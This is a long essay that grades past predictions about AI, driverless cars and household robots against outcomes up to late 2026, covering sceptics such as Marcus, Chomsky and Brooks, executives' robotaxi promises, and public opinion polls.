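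In 2022, Douglas Hofstadter reported in The Economist that GPT-3 had given serious answers to nonsense questions, such as what the world record was for walking across the English Channel. He saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath its surface. The blog post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* countered that GPT-3 could identify such questions if the user warned it to expect them and told it to answer them with "yo be real". Readers who tried this got mixed results. GPT-3 sometimes gave the same reply to an obscure but sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents.

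One reader pointed out that the warning gave away much of the answer. Suppose a model starts out assuming that one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To become 80% sure about a particular question, it has to move from odds of 1 to 9,999 to odds of 4 to 1, so it needs evidence about 40,000 times likelier to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. If the warning raises the starting assumption to one in three, evidence eight times likelier is enough, and an odd pair of words might supply that. This was a good defence of Hofstadter's test, but it didn't last the year. Another reader reported in the comments that ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022, dealt with all of his questions correctly without a warning. (Somebody else noted that the Channel question does have an answer, because an asylum seeker once walked through the tunnel in 11 hours.)

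"I never imagined that computers would rival, let alone surpass, human intelligence," Hofstadter said in an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* and posted in June 2023. He had thought that anything close to a human mind was hundreds of years away, but now part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. The change was probably less sudden than it looked, since the person who posted the transcript wrote that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

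In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made the most sweeping denial (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They wrote that the arrival of machines that match human understanding "has not and will not — and, we submit, cannot — occur" while programs like ChatGPT dominate AI. They argued that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain. For example, a program can predict that an apple will fall, but cannot explain that it would have stayed put without gravity. They also made the testable prediction that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that nobody can reason with him.

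On the day Chomsky's claim was published, a member of the forum MetaFilter posted ChatGPT's reply, which interpreted the sentence correctly, in *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson got the same result and, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, found it bizarre that Chomsky had not tried the sentence himself. Aaronson was working for OpenAI at the time, but anybody could repeat the test. Current models also parse the sentence correctly and explain the apple example when asked.

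Marcus defended Chomsky, with reservations, in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*. He granted that the examples were anecdotal, and argued that single examples prove little anyway because ChatGPT's answers vary so much. He thought Chomsky was still right that language models don't reliably understand the world. His argument is a reasonable defence of the claim that models don't reliably do something, which takes many trials to judge, but a much weaker defence of the claim that they cannot do it.

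### Denials with a deadline

After ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. Aaronson recounts in *On overexcitable children* that GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam three months later. Caplan held off conceding the bet on a technicality, but he said publicly that he had been wrong, after dozens of successful predictions. He had allowed about six years, so the ratio of the time it took to the time he allowed is at most 0.04.

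| Who and when | What a machine could not do | Scope | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | Beat humans at Go for "a hundred years" or more | All machines | 2097 | Failed in 2016 | at most 0.19 |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Know what it is talking about | GPT-3 | none | Fair at the time; newer models pass such tests | none |
| LeCun, 2022 | Learn from text that an object moves with its table | A method | none | Failed by 2023 | none |
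| Hofstadter, 2022 | Recognise nonsense questions | GPT-3 | none | Fair without a warning; ChatGPT passed the same year | none |
| Chomsky and co-authors, 2023 | Understand and explain as humans do | A method | none | Language example failed at once; wider claim disputed | none |
| Caplan, 2023 | Get A's on his exams | All AI | 2029 | GPT-4 got an A within three months | at most 0.04 |

Denials without a date get no ratio, which makes the people who made them look better than they should. LeCun's "never" was a bolder forecast than Caplan's "not before 2029", yet only Caplan's gets a bad ratio. But people remember these cases partly because they went wrong, which makes sceptics look worse. A fairer test of scepticism would follow one sceptic who made many predictions, including dull ones, and later graded them.

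### Gary Marcus's record

Marcus has done this more than any other prominent critic of language models. In 2022, after Elon Musk suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the range of human intelligence) would arrive by 2029, Marcus listed five things he expected no AI to manage by then:

- follow a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
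- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if machines managed any three of the tasks. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stakes to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but Musk didn't take the bet.

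The list still has three years left, and forecasters have long expected Marcus to lose. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of his five tasks before 2030. Cooking looks like the task AI is least likely to do by then. The other four involve text, video, code and mathematics, where models have improved fastest.

On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed a shorter bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which leave out physical ones such as cooking. Four are things an ordinary adult might do: follow a film, follow a novel, write short biographies without making anything up, and learn a new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and writing 10,000 lines of code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-level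 books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries and converting proofs. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus picks.

At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if he has a 91% chance of winning. But each man has promised to donate his stake to a charity of his own choice even if he wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they look. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. Even if machines manage all six of the easier tasks, he needs them to manage two of the four hardest. The proofs are the most likely of those four, and the bet could then depend on whether the judges accept a famous mathematical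 result as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery.

Marcus's yearly predictions have done much better by his own count. In *Review of past predictions*, he called all seven of his predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced that December. He correctly predicted price wars, no GPT-5 and no solution to false answers. Some of his other verdicts are generous. A critic who examined the seven at Marcus's request suggested writing out the opposite of each prediction and asking which version fitted the year better. Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, but he reported only that there were "many", which could mean more than ten and so fit the opposite prediction. He had also predicted modest profits, but by his own account most of the companies lost money.

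In the same review, Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding. He also thought that his prediction of a year of disillusionment was overstated and that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared. He counted his December 2022 warning that chatbots would play a part in people's deaths as confirmed in 2023.

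Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. He counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, but did not name the miss. Several were almost certain to come true, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Others contradicted confident forecasts. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus publicly offered to bet against him in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus also expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to be endlessly hyped and mostly unreliable. Newport agrees in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents disappointed outside programming, and describes one that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu.

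His prediction that language models would go on giving confident false answers has held up best. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, including those it declines. In late 2026 the lowest rate was about 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% in the firm's November results. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly.

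Marcus was therefore right that the problem would persist, and it lasted longer than many people expected. But the low rates are evidence against any stronger claim that language models inevitably make up answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, presumably because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, so developers seem to have some choice in how often their models guess.

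Marcus has done worst on the pace of progress. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and he considers this confirmed because industry insiders said in late 2024 that simply making models larger was bringing diminishing returns. If he meant only that method, he has a case. But as with Go, a sound objection to one method was a poor guide to what machines would do. Developers had other methods, including rewarding models for correct answers and giving them more time to reason. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that these kept working and that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Marcus dismissed a 2025 forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy", but it turned out well.

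### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

When a machine does something sceptics said it couldn't, they can make the good point that passing a test doesn't necessarily show the ability the test was meant to detect. Deep Blue won at chess without the general intelligence that Hofstadter had expected a champion program to have. A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that ChatGPT only seems to interpret sentences. Aaronson replied that, in that case, language models also only seem to write working code and will only seem to change civilisation. The commenter agreed, and added that seeming to do things would no longer be enough once people needed a system that actually cared about something.

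If a machine that only imitates an ability would behave differently from one that has it, a sceptic can name a task on which the imitation will fail, and other people can score that prediction. Otherwise, the sceptic's claim may still be true, but no record of machines' performance will confirm or refute it.

Opponents of these claims complain that the criteria only ever get harder to meet. In 1997 a New York Times reporter wrote that victory over a Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". By 2014 programs were getting close to such a victory, and Levinovitz argued that computers couldn't win at anything "until they can experience real joy in victory and sadness in defeat", a claim that no Go result could disprove.

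Changing a criterion can be legitimate, however. LeCun recalled in 2022 that before AlphaGo the best players thought they were two or three stones short of perfect play, when the real gap was nine or ten. If people are that bad at Go, a machine can beat them without being especially intelligent, and nobody could have known this in 1997. The honest course is to admit that the old test was poor and to name the next one before a machine has passed it. Marcus objects to changes in the other direction, and expects people to keep weakening the definition of AGI until something meets it.

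His bet with Brundage deals with both complaints better than most. They agreed in advance that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. When the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they openly made it easier. A system now has to convert 20 papers out of 20, and the papers may rely only on results already in, or within easy reach of, existing computer-checked libraries. One reader immediately objected that Pulitzers and Nobel prizes are beyond nearly everybody, so tasks at that level require more than general intelligence. The judges will also have to decide what counts as "engaging" or "Oscar-caliber", which may take months.

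## How accurate were predictions about driverless cars and household robots?

Sceptics have done better on machines that move in the physical world, although one of their best-known claims about driving was wrong. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers would take over work that people can write down as rules. They expected driving in traffic to stay with humans, and gave the example of a truck driver turning left across oncoming cars. They wrote that so many factors affect the turn that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind it.

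Early evidence supported skeptics of driverless cars. In March 2004, the US military research agency DARPA held a desert race for robot vehicles, and the best one covered about seven miles of a 142-mile course with no ordinary traffic. But in October 2010, Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles with only occasional human control.

People now quote the claim about the left turn as a classic blunder. Levy and Murnane gave no date, so the claim has no timing ratio. They were right that nobody would write out all the rules, and as with Go, engineers got around much of the problem by having machines learn from examples. Left turns also stayed difficult for years. In 2018 people near Phoenix were complaining that test vans from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, hesitated over them.

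### What Musk and the carmakers promised

After 2010 most of the errors went the other way, as executives promised driverless cars within a few years.

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | True in Phoenix suburbs in 2020 | 1.6 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Not yet | at least 1.8 |
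| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels for ride services | 2021 | Not yet | at least 1.9 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Small paid service in 2022, since closed | at least 2.2 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Not yet | at least 4.5 |

Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla did not make the trip that year.

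*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reproduces a longer list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars, taken from a 2017 snapshot of executives' predictions. Brooks judges that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 has come true, even late. He is a sceptic who chose the list himself and graded it by a strict definition of self-driving, so this result may exaggerate how badly the industry did. But the carmakers in the table above also did badly at forecasting their own products.

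### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Even so, driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo has 4,000 cars and operates in 15 US cities, according to Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026). When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 cities, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) put it at 13 metropolitan areas. Herger also cites Bloomberg's estimates that San Francisco has more than 1,200 of the cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, which together make up about two-thirds of the fleet.

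Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

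Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing. By 20 August 2026, its cars in Austin appeared to be running without human supervisors (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By November, it was also carrying passengers in Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). In October, Musk declared victory after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Amazon's Zoox runs a third, smaller service in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas.

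Waymo's cars have no driver on board, but remote workers can advise them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a question to a worker and can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. About half of the workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo told Congress that these workers had never driven a car remotely. Some US staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training, as Reuters reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

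### A robot in every home

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote an article called "A Robot in Every Home" for the January 2007 issue of Scientific American. He compared robotics with the computer industry of thirty years before, when hobbyists were building machines that few people could see a use for. Gates gave no date for the future his title suggests, and wrote that nobody could say when or whether the industry would take off.

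South Korea's government was bolder. Gates mentioned that its information ministry hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013. A few months later, the BBC reported that the ministry expected this between 2015 and 2020. The country missed both dates, even if robot vacuum cleaners count. The ratio is at least 2.8 for the 2013 date and at least 1.4 for 2020.

Cleaning robots did sell. In his August 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks says one company he co-founded has put 55 million of them in homes. This fits one of Gates's less quoted guesses, that household robots would be specialised and look so unlike science-fiction robots that people might not call them robots. Gates also thought they would probably give elderly people physical help, which they don't yet do.

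General-purpose household robots are still mostly demonstrations. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and planned to have remote workers guide it through chores it could not do alone. Brooks wrote in his January 2026 scorecard that every humanoid company's plan for customers' homes relied on remote operators. He credited Amazon's Astro and a vacuum cleaner made by Matic with impressive navigation, but neither can handle a step. A few days later, at a trade show in Las Vegas, Roborock showed a vacuum with wheeled legs that climbed stairs. It still can't open a door or find its way through a stranger's cluttered house, as a small child can.

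### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He is unusual in having published so many at once and kept the original wording. He co-founded both the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot and Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he knows the field well but also has a commercial reason to doubt machines with legs. He used three labels:

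- **NET**, "no earlier than", means that the event will not happen before the stated year.
- **BY** means that it will have happened by that year.
- **NIML**, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, which begins just after his 95th birthday.

Brooks's August 2026 review contains 19 dates in its table on driving and 20 in its table on robotics and AI. Some items have two or three dates, and five of the driving dates concern flying or electric cars. Brooks treats 10 of the driving dates and 13 of the robotics and AI dates as resolved. Of these 23 dates, 18 are marked NET ("no earlier than" a given year), four are marked BY (by a given year) and one is a plain year.

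This mix makes Brooks's record look better than it is, because a no-earlier-than claim is easy to satisfy with a late enough date. Anyone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every item would have a nearly perfect record by now. Brooks's dates were less cautious than that, and they contradicted what companies were saying. He predicted that driverless taxis would reach ten big US cities no earlier than 2025, at a time when General Motors was promising a large service for 2019. He deserves credit for that, but his score is weak evidence of whether he could have named the right year.

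His predictions are more informative when he gave both an earliest and a latest date. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031. Because no city is close to doing this, he has already claimed the earliest date as correct and thinks the latest date is "in grave danger".

The BY items are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the four were about what academics and journalists would say about the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The fourth was that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks counts language models as this, though he admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea what it would be. But language models are deep neural networks, as he explains elsewhere in the January scorecard, so a stricter grader would not count this prediction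 as correct.

He can also grade himself harshly. He predicted that by 2025 people would be using conversational agents that remember long-term context and don't fall into obvious patterns, and he marked this as too optimistic. A more lenient grader might have counted it as correct, because ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on a user's past conversations in April 2025.

Brooks's original prediction was that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In August 2026, more than a year before 2028 began, he declared it correct, even though he had made the test harder to pass by counting services that use remote helpers. He reasoned that Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and would reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. But by October Waymo was already in 15 cities, triple its 2025 total, and tripling again in 2027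 would bring it to 45.

Brooks will probably still be right. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, but the number of cities it serves will not grow fivefold, and Tesla mostly operates in places that Waymo already serves. The result could still depend on which cities count as served. Waymo's San Francisco service extends to San Jose, which is itself one of the 100 biggest cities, and several suburbs of Phoenix are also on that list. Brooks should therefore have waited until the prediction's date to judge it.

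**Care robots for the elderly, no earlier than 2028.** Such a robot could help an old person with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. Brooks called this prediction early too, and the evidence is much stronger here. In January he mentioned a few laboratory demonstrations of single tasks. By August he still knew of none that worked "again and again". A robot for several tasks would then need to be tested, approved and manufactured within 16 months.

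Brooks says he was right about the date and also "way too optimistic", because he had expected governments to fund the basic research. Both can be true. If such a robot arrives in 2040, his claim that it would come no earlier than 2028 will have been correct, but anyone who read 2028 as his best guess will have underestimated the wait by a factor of 2.2.

Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off locations in a major US city, "even in a restricted geographical area", would arrive no earlier than 2032. On a plain reading, one has existed since June 2024, when Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everybody. Brooks had allowed at least 14 years and it took six and a half, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at most 0.46. In his 2025 update he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", but he doesn't count the prediction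 as failed. His list of open items is consistent only if he has removed this one.

His main argument is that Waymo's cars are not really driverless. When he wrote the prediction, companies were promising cars that would need no human input beyond a destination. Waymo's cars have remote advisers who can tell them to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. He thinks this also matters commercially, because the purpose of removing the driver was to avoid paying one.

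A power cut that disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025 gave the argument some support. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but unlike human taxi drivers, they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A backlog of requests built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

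How often the cars need help is harder to establish. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about this in February 2026. Brooks wrote in January that people believed it happened "every few miles". Hubbard analyses California data showing 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles (about one every 200 miles). The figure may leave out requests that staff answer while a car is moving.

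Waymo's staffing allows a rough check of these rates. In February its cars drove about four million miles a week, and keeping 70 people on duty at all times takes a total of 11,760 working hours a week. If the cars had asked for help every five miles, each worker on duty would have had to answer a request every 53 seconds without a break. At the California rate, each would have received one about every 36 minutes. The five-mile rate is just about possible if most answers take a single click, but the California rate seems far more likely to be close to the truth.

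Brooks's complaint about what companies promised is legitimate, but his prediction was still wrong. "Driverless" ordinarily means that nobody is driving, and a remote adviser whom the car contacts every 200 miles and can overrule is not a driver. Brooks is also inconsistent, because he accepts remote helpers when he counts cities towards the total of 50, and his prediction would have been wrong if he had accepted them here too.

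His better objection rests on the word "arbitrary". Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own door, whereas he said in 2018 that the service should match what Uber and ordinary taxis could do. One might therefore call the prediction partly right, but most passengers would say that the service he expected no earlier than 2032 is already here.

The dispute also affects an older prediction. Brooks said that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, would come no earlier than 2021. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. If the suburbs count as part of the city, his prediction was off by three months.

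### Why physical work took longer

A language model can be useful even if one answer in a hundred is wrong, because somebody can check its answers. A car needs to be far more reliable. A car that drove 99.99% of its miles without a crash, and crashed once in each of the remaining miles, would crash 100 times in a million miles, about 25 times the human rate in the Waymo study.

The last few errors are the hardest to remove because they come from situations that engineers have rarely or never seen. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting such situations as the company enters new cities. Brooks saw an example outside his house, where a delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet on a steep street. A Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and he stood in front of it to stop it. He thinks any human driver would have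 understood the situation and turned round. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents and kept them off for more than two months.

Household robots pose a harder mechanical problem than cars. A car has three main controls (steering, engine power and braking), while a humanoid has around 80 joints by Brooks's estimate. Its hands also need a sense of touch, which people use to find things in a bag without looking and to adjust their grip when something slips. Brooks argues that companies are training robots on the wrong data, because video shows how a hand moves but not the forces involved. Suction grippers have improved a lot since 2018, but they avoid the problem because their flexible cups adapt to the object. Brooks has seen very little progress with jointed hands.

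A robot strong enough to hold up a falling adult can also injure one. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a walking robot may fall on someone when its motors stop. Some manufacturers are making their humanoids lighter, which reduces the danger but leaves them too weak for much of the work in elder care. Brooks also wrote in January that humanoids' batteries lasted minutes rather than hours.

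Cost and regulation slow deployment even when a machine works. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, and Hubbard notes that empty cars still need remote help. Tesla has expanded fastest in Texas and Florida, where it faces fewer rules. Kothari writes that its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have supervising drivers because California requires them. Unlike a software company, which can release a chatbot to most of the world on the same day, a taxi company has to buy cars and win permission state by state.

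### Predictions for 2026 to 2035

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for 2026 to 2035. They contain few numbers, so the last column below lists what could count against each one.

| Subject | Brooks's prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Waymo and Zoox will decide whether they succeed in the US; "No one else matters" | Another company runs one of the two biggest services |
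| Humanoid robots | Dexterity in regular use will stay "pathetic" beside human hands; walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people without new mechanical designs | Ordinary homes or hospitals use walking humanoids of today's design for close physical work |
| Neural computation | Several rivals to today's simple artificial neurons will appear, but no clear winner | The leading AI models all switch to one of them |
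| Language models | The key ones will be able to explain which data led to an answer, and other software will box them in | The most widely used models do without either |
| Quantum computers | Successful ones will simulate physical systems directly | A general-purpose quantum computer breaks encryption in real use |

Brooks's ten-year prediction about driverless cars already looks somewhat doubtful after less than a year. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service, and that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla launched that car, the Cybercab, in Austin in September. Tesla also now serves more cities than Zoox, which casts doubt on his claim that "no one else matters". He was more accurate about Waymo's lead. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla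 announced that total on 2 December, compared with more than 200 million miles for Waymo. Tesla did not make clear whether its total included supervised driving.

Brooks's forecast about humanoids has held so far. It conflicts with one he cites from the head of a humanoid company, who says that the robots will be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Brooks replies that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast. He will have been wrong about the robots' safety if even one million American homes have a walking humanoid by then and the robots work close to people without hurting them.

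## What did ordinary people predict in polls, on forums and in bets?

Brooks, Marcus and Musk make predictions about machines partly because it is their job. Most people make them only when a pollster asks or when they are arguing online, and a few are confident enough to bet. Polls are the best evidence about the general public because they reach people who would never volunteer a forecast. But pollsters mostly ask how people feel about robots, and the predictions they do ask for are usually vague, with deadlines decades away.

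### Computers that talk and make art

In April 2010 American pollsters telephoned 1,546 adults and asked them about things that might happen by 2050. They asked 779 of them how likely it was that there would be "computers that can carry on a conversation just like a human being". Pew Research Center's *Life in 2050* (2010) reports that 28% of this group thought it would definitely happen, 53% thought it probably would, and 18% thought it would not.

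Pew described this as passing the Turing test. GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, which was 25 years before the 2050 deadline, so the 81% were right. For the 18% who thought it would take more than 40 years, the timing ratio is at most 15 ÷ 40 = 0.38.

The majority's success is less impressive because people agreed with most of the predictions they heard. More than half said yes to 19 of the 28 items, including a cure for cancer, another world war and a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States, and 41% expected Jesus Christ to return by 2050. Someone who answers "probably" to anything that sounds possible would have been right about talking computers without knowing anything about them. Still, only two items got more support than talking computers (a woman president, and Americans having to work into their seventies), so the respondents weren't agreeing at random.

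The 81% is the share of people who said yes, and we can't work out from it how probable people thought the outcome was. If everybody who said yes meant 60% and everybody who said no meant 40%, the average probability was only 56%, which gives a Brier score of 0.19. If they meant 95% and 30%, the average was 83%, which scores 0.03. Both cases would produce the same poll result, so the public can't be credited with the excellent score of 0.04 that comes from treating the 81% as a probability.

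In February 2014 Pew asked 1,001 adults whether, within the next 50 years, computers would be as good as people at making "important works of art", for example in painting, film, fiction or music. *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (Smith, Rainie and Dimock, 2014) reports that 51% said yes and 45% said no. Its summary describes the prediction as computers making art "indistinguishable from that produced by humans", which is a much easier standard. AI has arguably met that standard for pictures, about 40 years early. In 2024 about 11,000 of Scott Alexander's readers tried to tell AI images from human art, and the median score was 60%, when guessing would get 50%. Alexander had chosen AI images without obvious flaws, which made them harder to spot. Whether a computer has made an *important* work of art is still a matter of opinion, so the prediction as Pew worded it in the question remains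 open until 2064.

### Robots at work and at home

In a Pew survey from the summer of 2015, 65% of 2,001 adults expected robots and computers to do "much of the work currently done by humans" within 50 years (Smith, 2016, *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*). Yet 80% of the 1,100 workers in the sample thought their own job would definitely or probably still exist in its current form.

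A worker can consistently believe both things by expecting machines to take other people's jobs, but workers as a group can't all be right. The 80% will only be correct if machines transform no more than a fifth of today's jobs, which few people would call "much of the work". About six in ten workers expected widespread automation, so at least four in ten must have given both answers. The deadline is 2065, so for now we can learn more from these answers about how people think than about how well they forecast.

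Education did not obviously make predictions more accurate. Among college graduates, 59% doubted that computers would match people at important art, compared with 45% of all respondents. Graduates were also more likely to think automation unlikely, by 37% to 28% of people who had not attended college. If one accepts that computers now make art as well as people do, the less educated respondents came closer to the truth. But they may just agree with predictions more often. In 2010, 59% of people with no college experience expected Jesus to return by 2050, compared with 19% of graduates. Those without college experience were also more likely to expect scientists to read thoughts from brain scans.

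In February and March 2012, interviewers for the European Commission's *Public Attitudes Towards Robots* (2012) visited 26,751 people in the 27 countries then in the EU. They asked, among other things, when it would become commonplace for robots to do housework. According to TheJournal.ie's *Average European believes robot housework still over 20 years away*, 8% said within five years and 30% gave the longest estimate, around 20 years or more. That 30% is a minority, so the headline is wrong to attribute its view to the average European.

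The article's examples of housework were hoovering and hanging out the washing, which lead to opposite verdicts. Robot vacuum cleaners were already on sale in 2012, but no household robot routinely hangs out washing yet. If "housework" means tasks like hanging out washing, the timing ratio is at least 2.9 for those who said five years and at least 1.5 for anyone who said ten. The 30% may still turn out to be right, or their prediction may also prove too early.

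Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) reports that people in countries with favourable views of robots tended to expect robots to do the chores in about ten years, and people in sceptical countries in more than twenty. Denmark, where 88% had a positive view, was the most optimistic, with 27% expecting this within five years. The people who liked robots most therefore seem to have made the worst predictions, perhaps because their forecasts partly reflected their hopes.

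### Short deadlines and better questions

Polls with short deadlines are rarer. In a 2017 Gallup poll, 13% of American workers thought they were likely to lose their jobs to new technology within five years, according to Slashdot's *Only 13 Percent of Americans Are Scared Robots Will Take Their Jobs*. US unemployment was about 3.5% at the end of 2022, so technology had clearly not caused mass unemployment, and most of the other 87% were presumably right. Gallup would have had to ask the same people again to find out how many of the 13% were right.

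*One in Four US Workers Say Technology Will Eliminate Job* (Albany CEO, 2017) reported that 26% of US workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within 20 years, while 45% thought this not at all likely. Graduates were much less worried than others about the next five years (5% against 16%), but equally worried about the next 20. Rugaber (2017) reported that in an Associated Press poll that October, most Americans considered their own jobs safe for at least a decade, a period that now has less than a year left.

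The best long-range test of the public's predictions is a 1998 Gallup poll about life in 2025, though it doesn't involve AI. Evans and Saad review it in *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*. The poll reached 1,055 people by landline, according to Chalaman New York (2025). Thirteen of the predictions are clear enough to judge. A majority expected nine of these developments, and four happened: a Black president, legal same-sex marriage, a deadly new disease and widespread remote work. The five that did not happen were a woman president, most people living to 100, a general cure for AIDS, a general cure for cancer, and online shopping replacing shops. A majority correctly doubted the remaining four: that ordinary Americans would travel in space, that mass transport would largely replace cars, that most people would be self-employed, and that humans would meet aliens.

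The public was right in four of its nine predictions that something would happen and in all four of its predictions that something wouldn't. Thirteen questions are too few to measure anything precisely, but this difference is to be expected if it is easy to be right when predicting that unusual events won't happen. The difference is also a reason not to make too much of the public's success in predicting talking computers.

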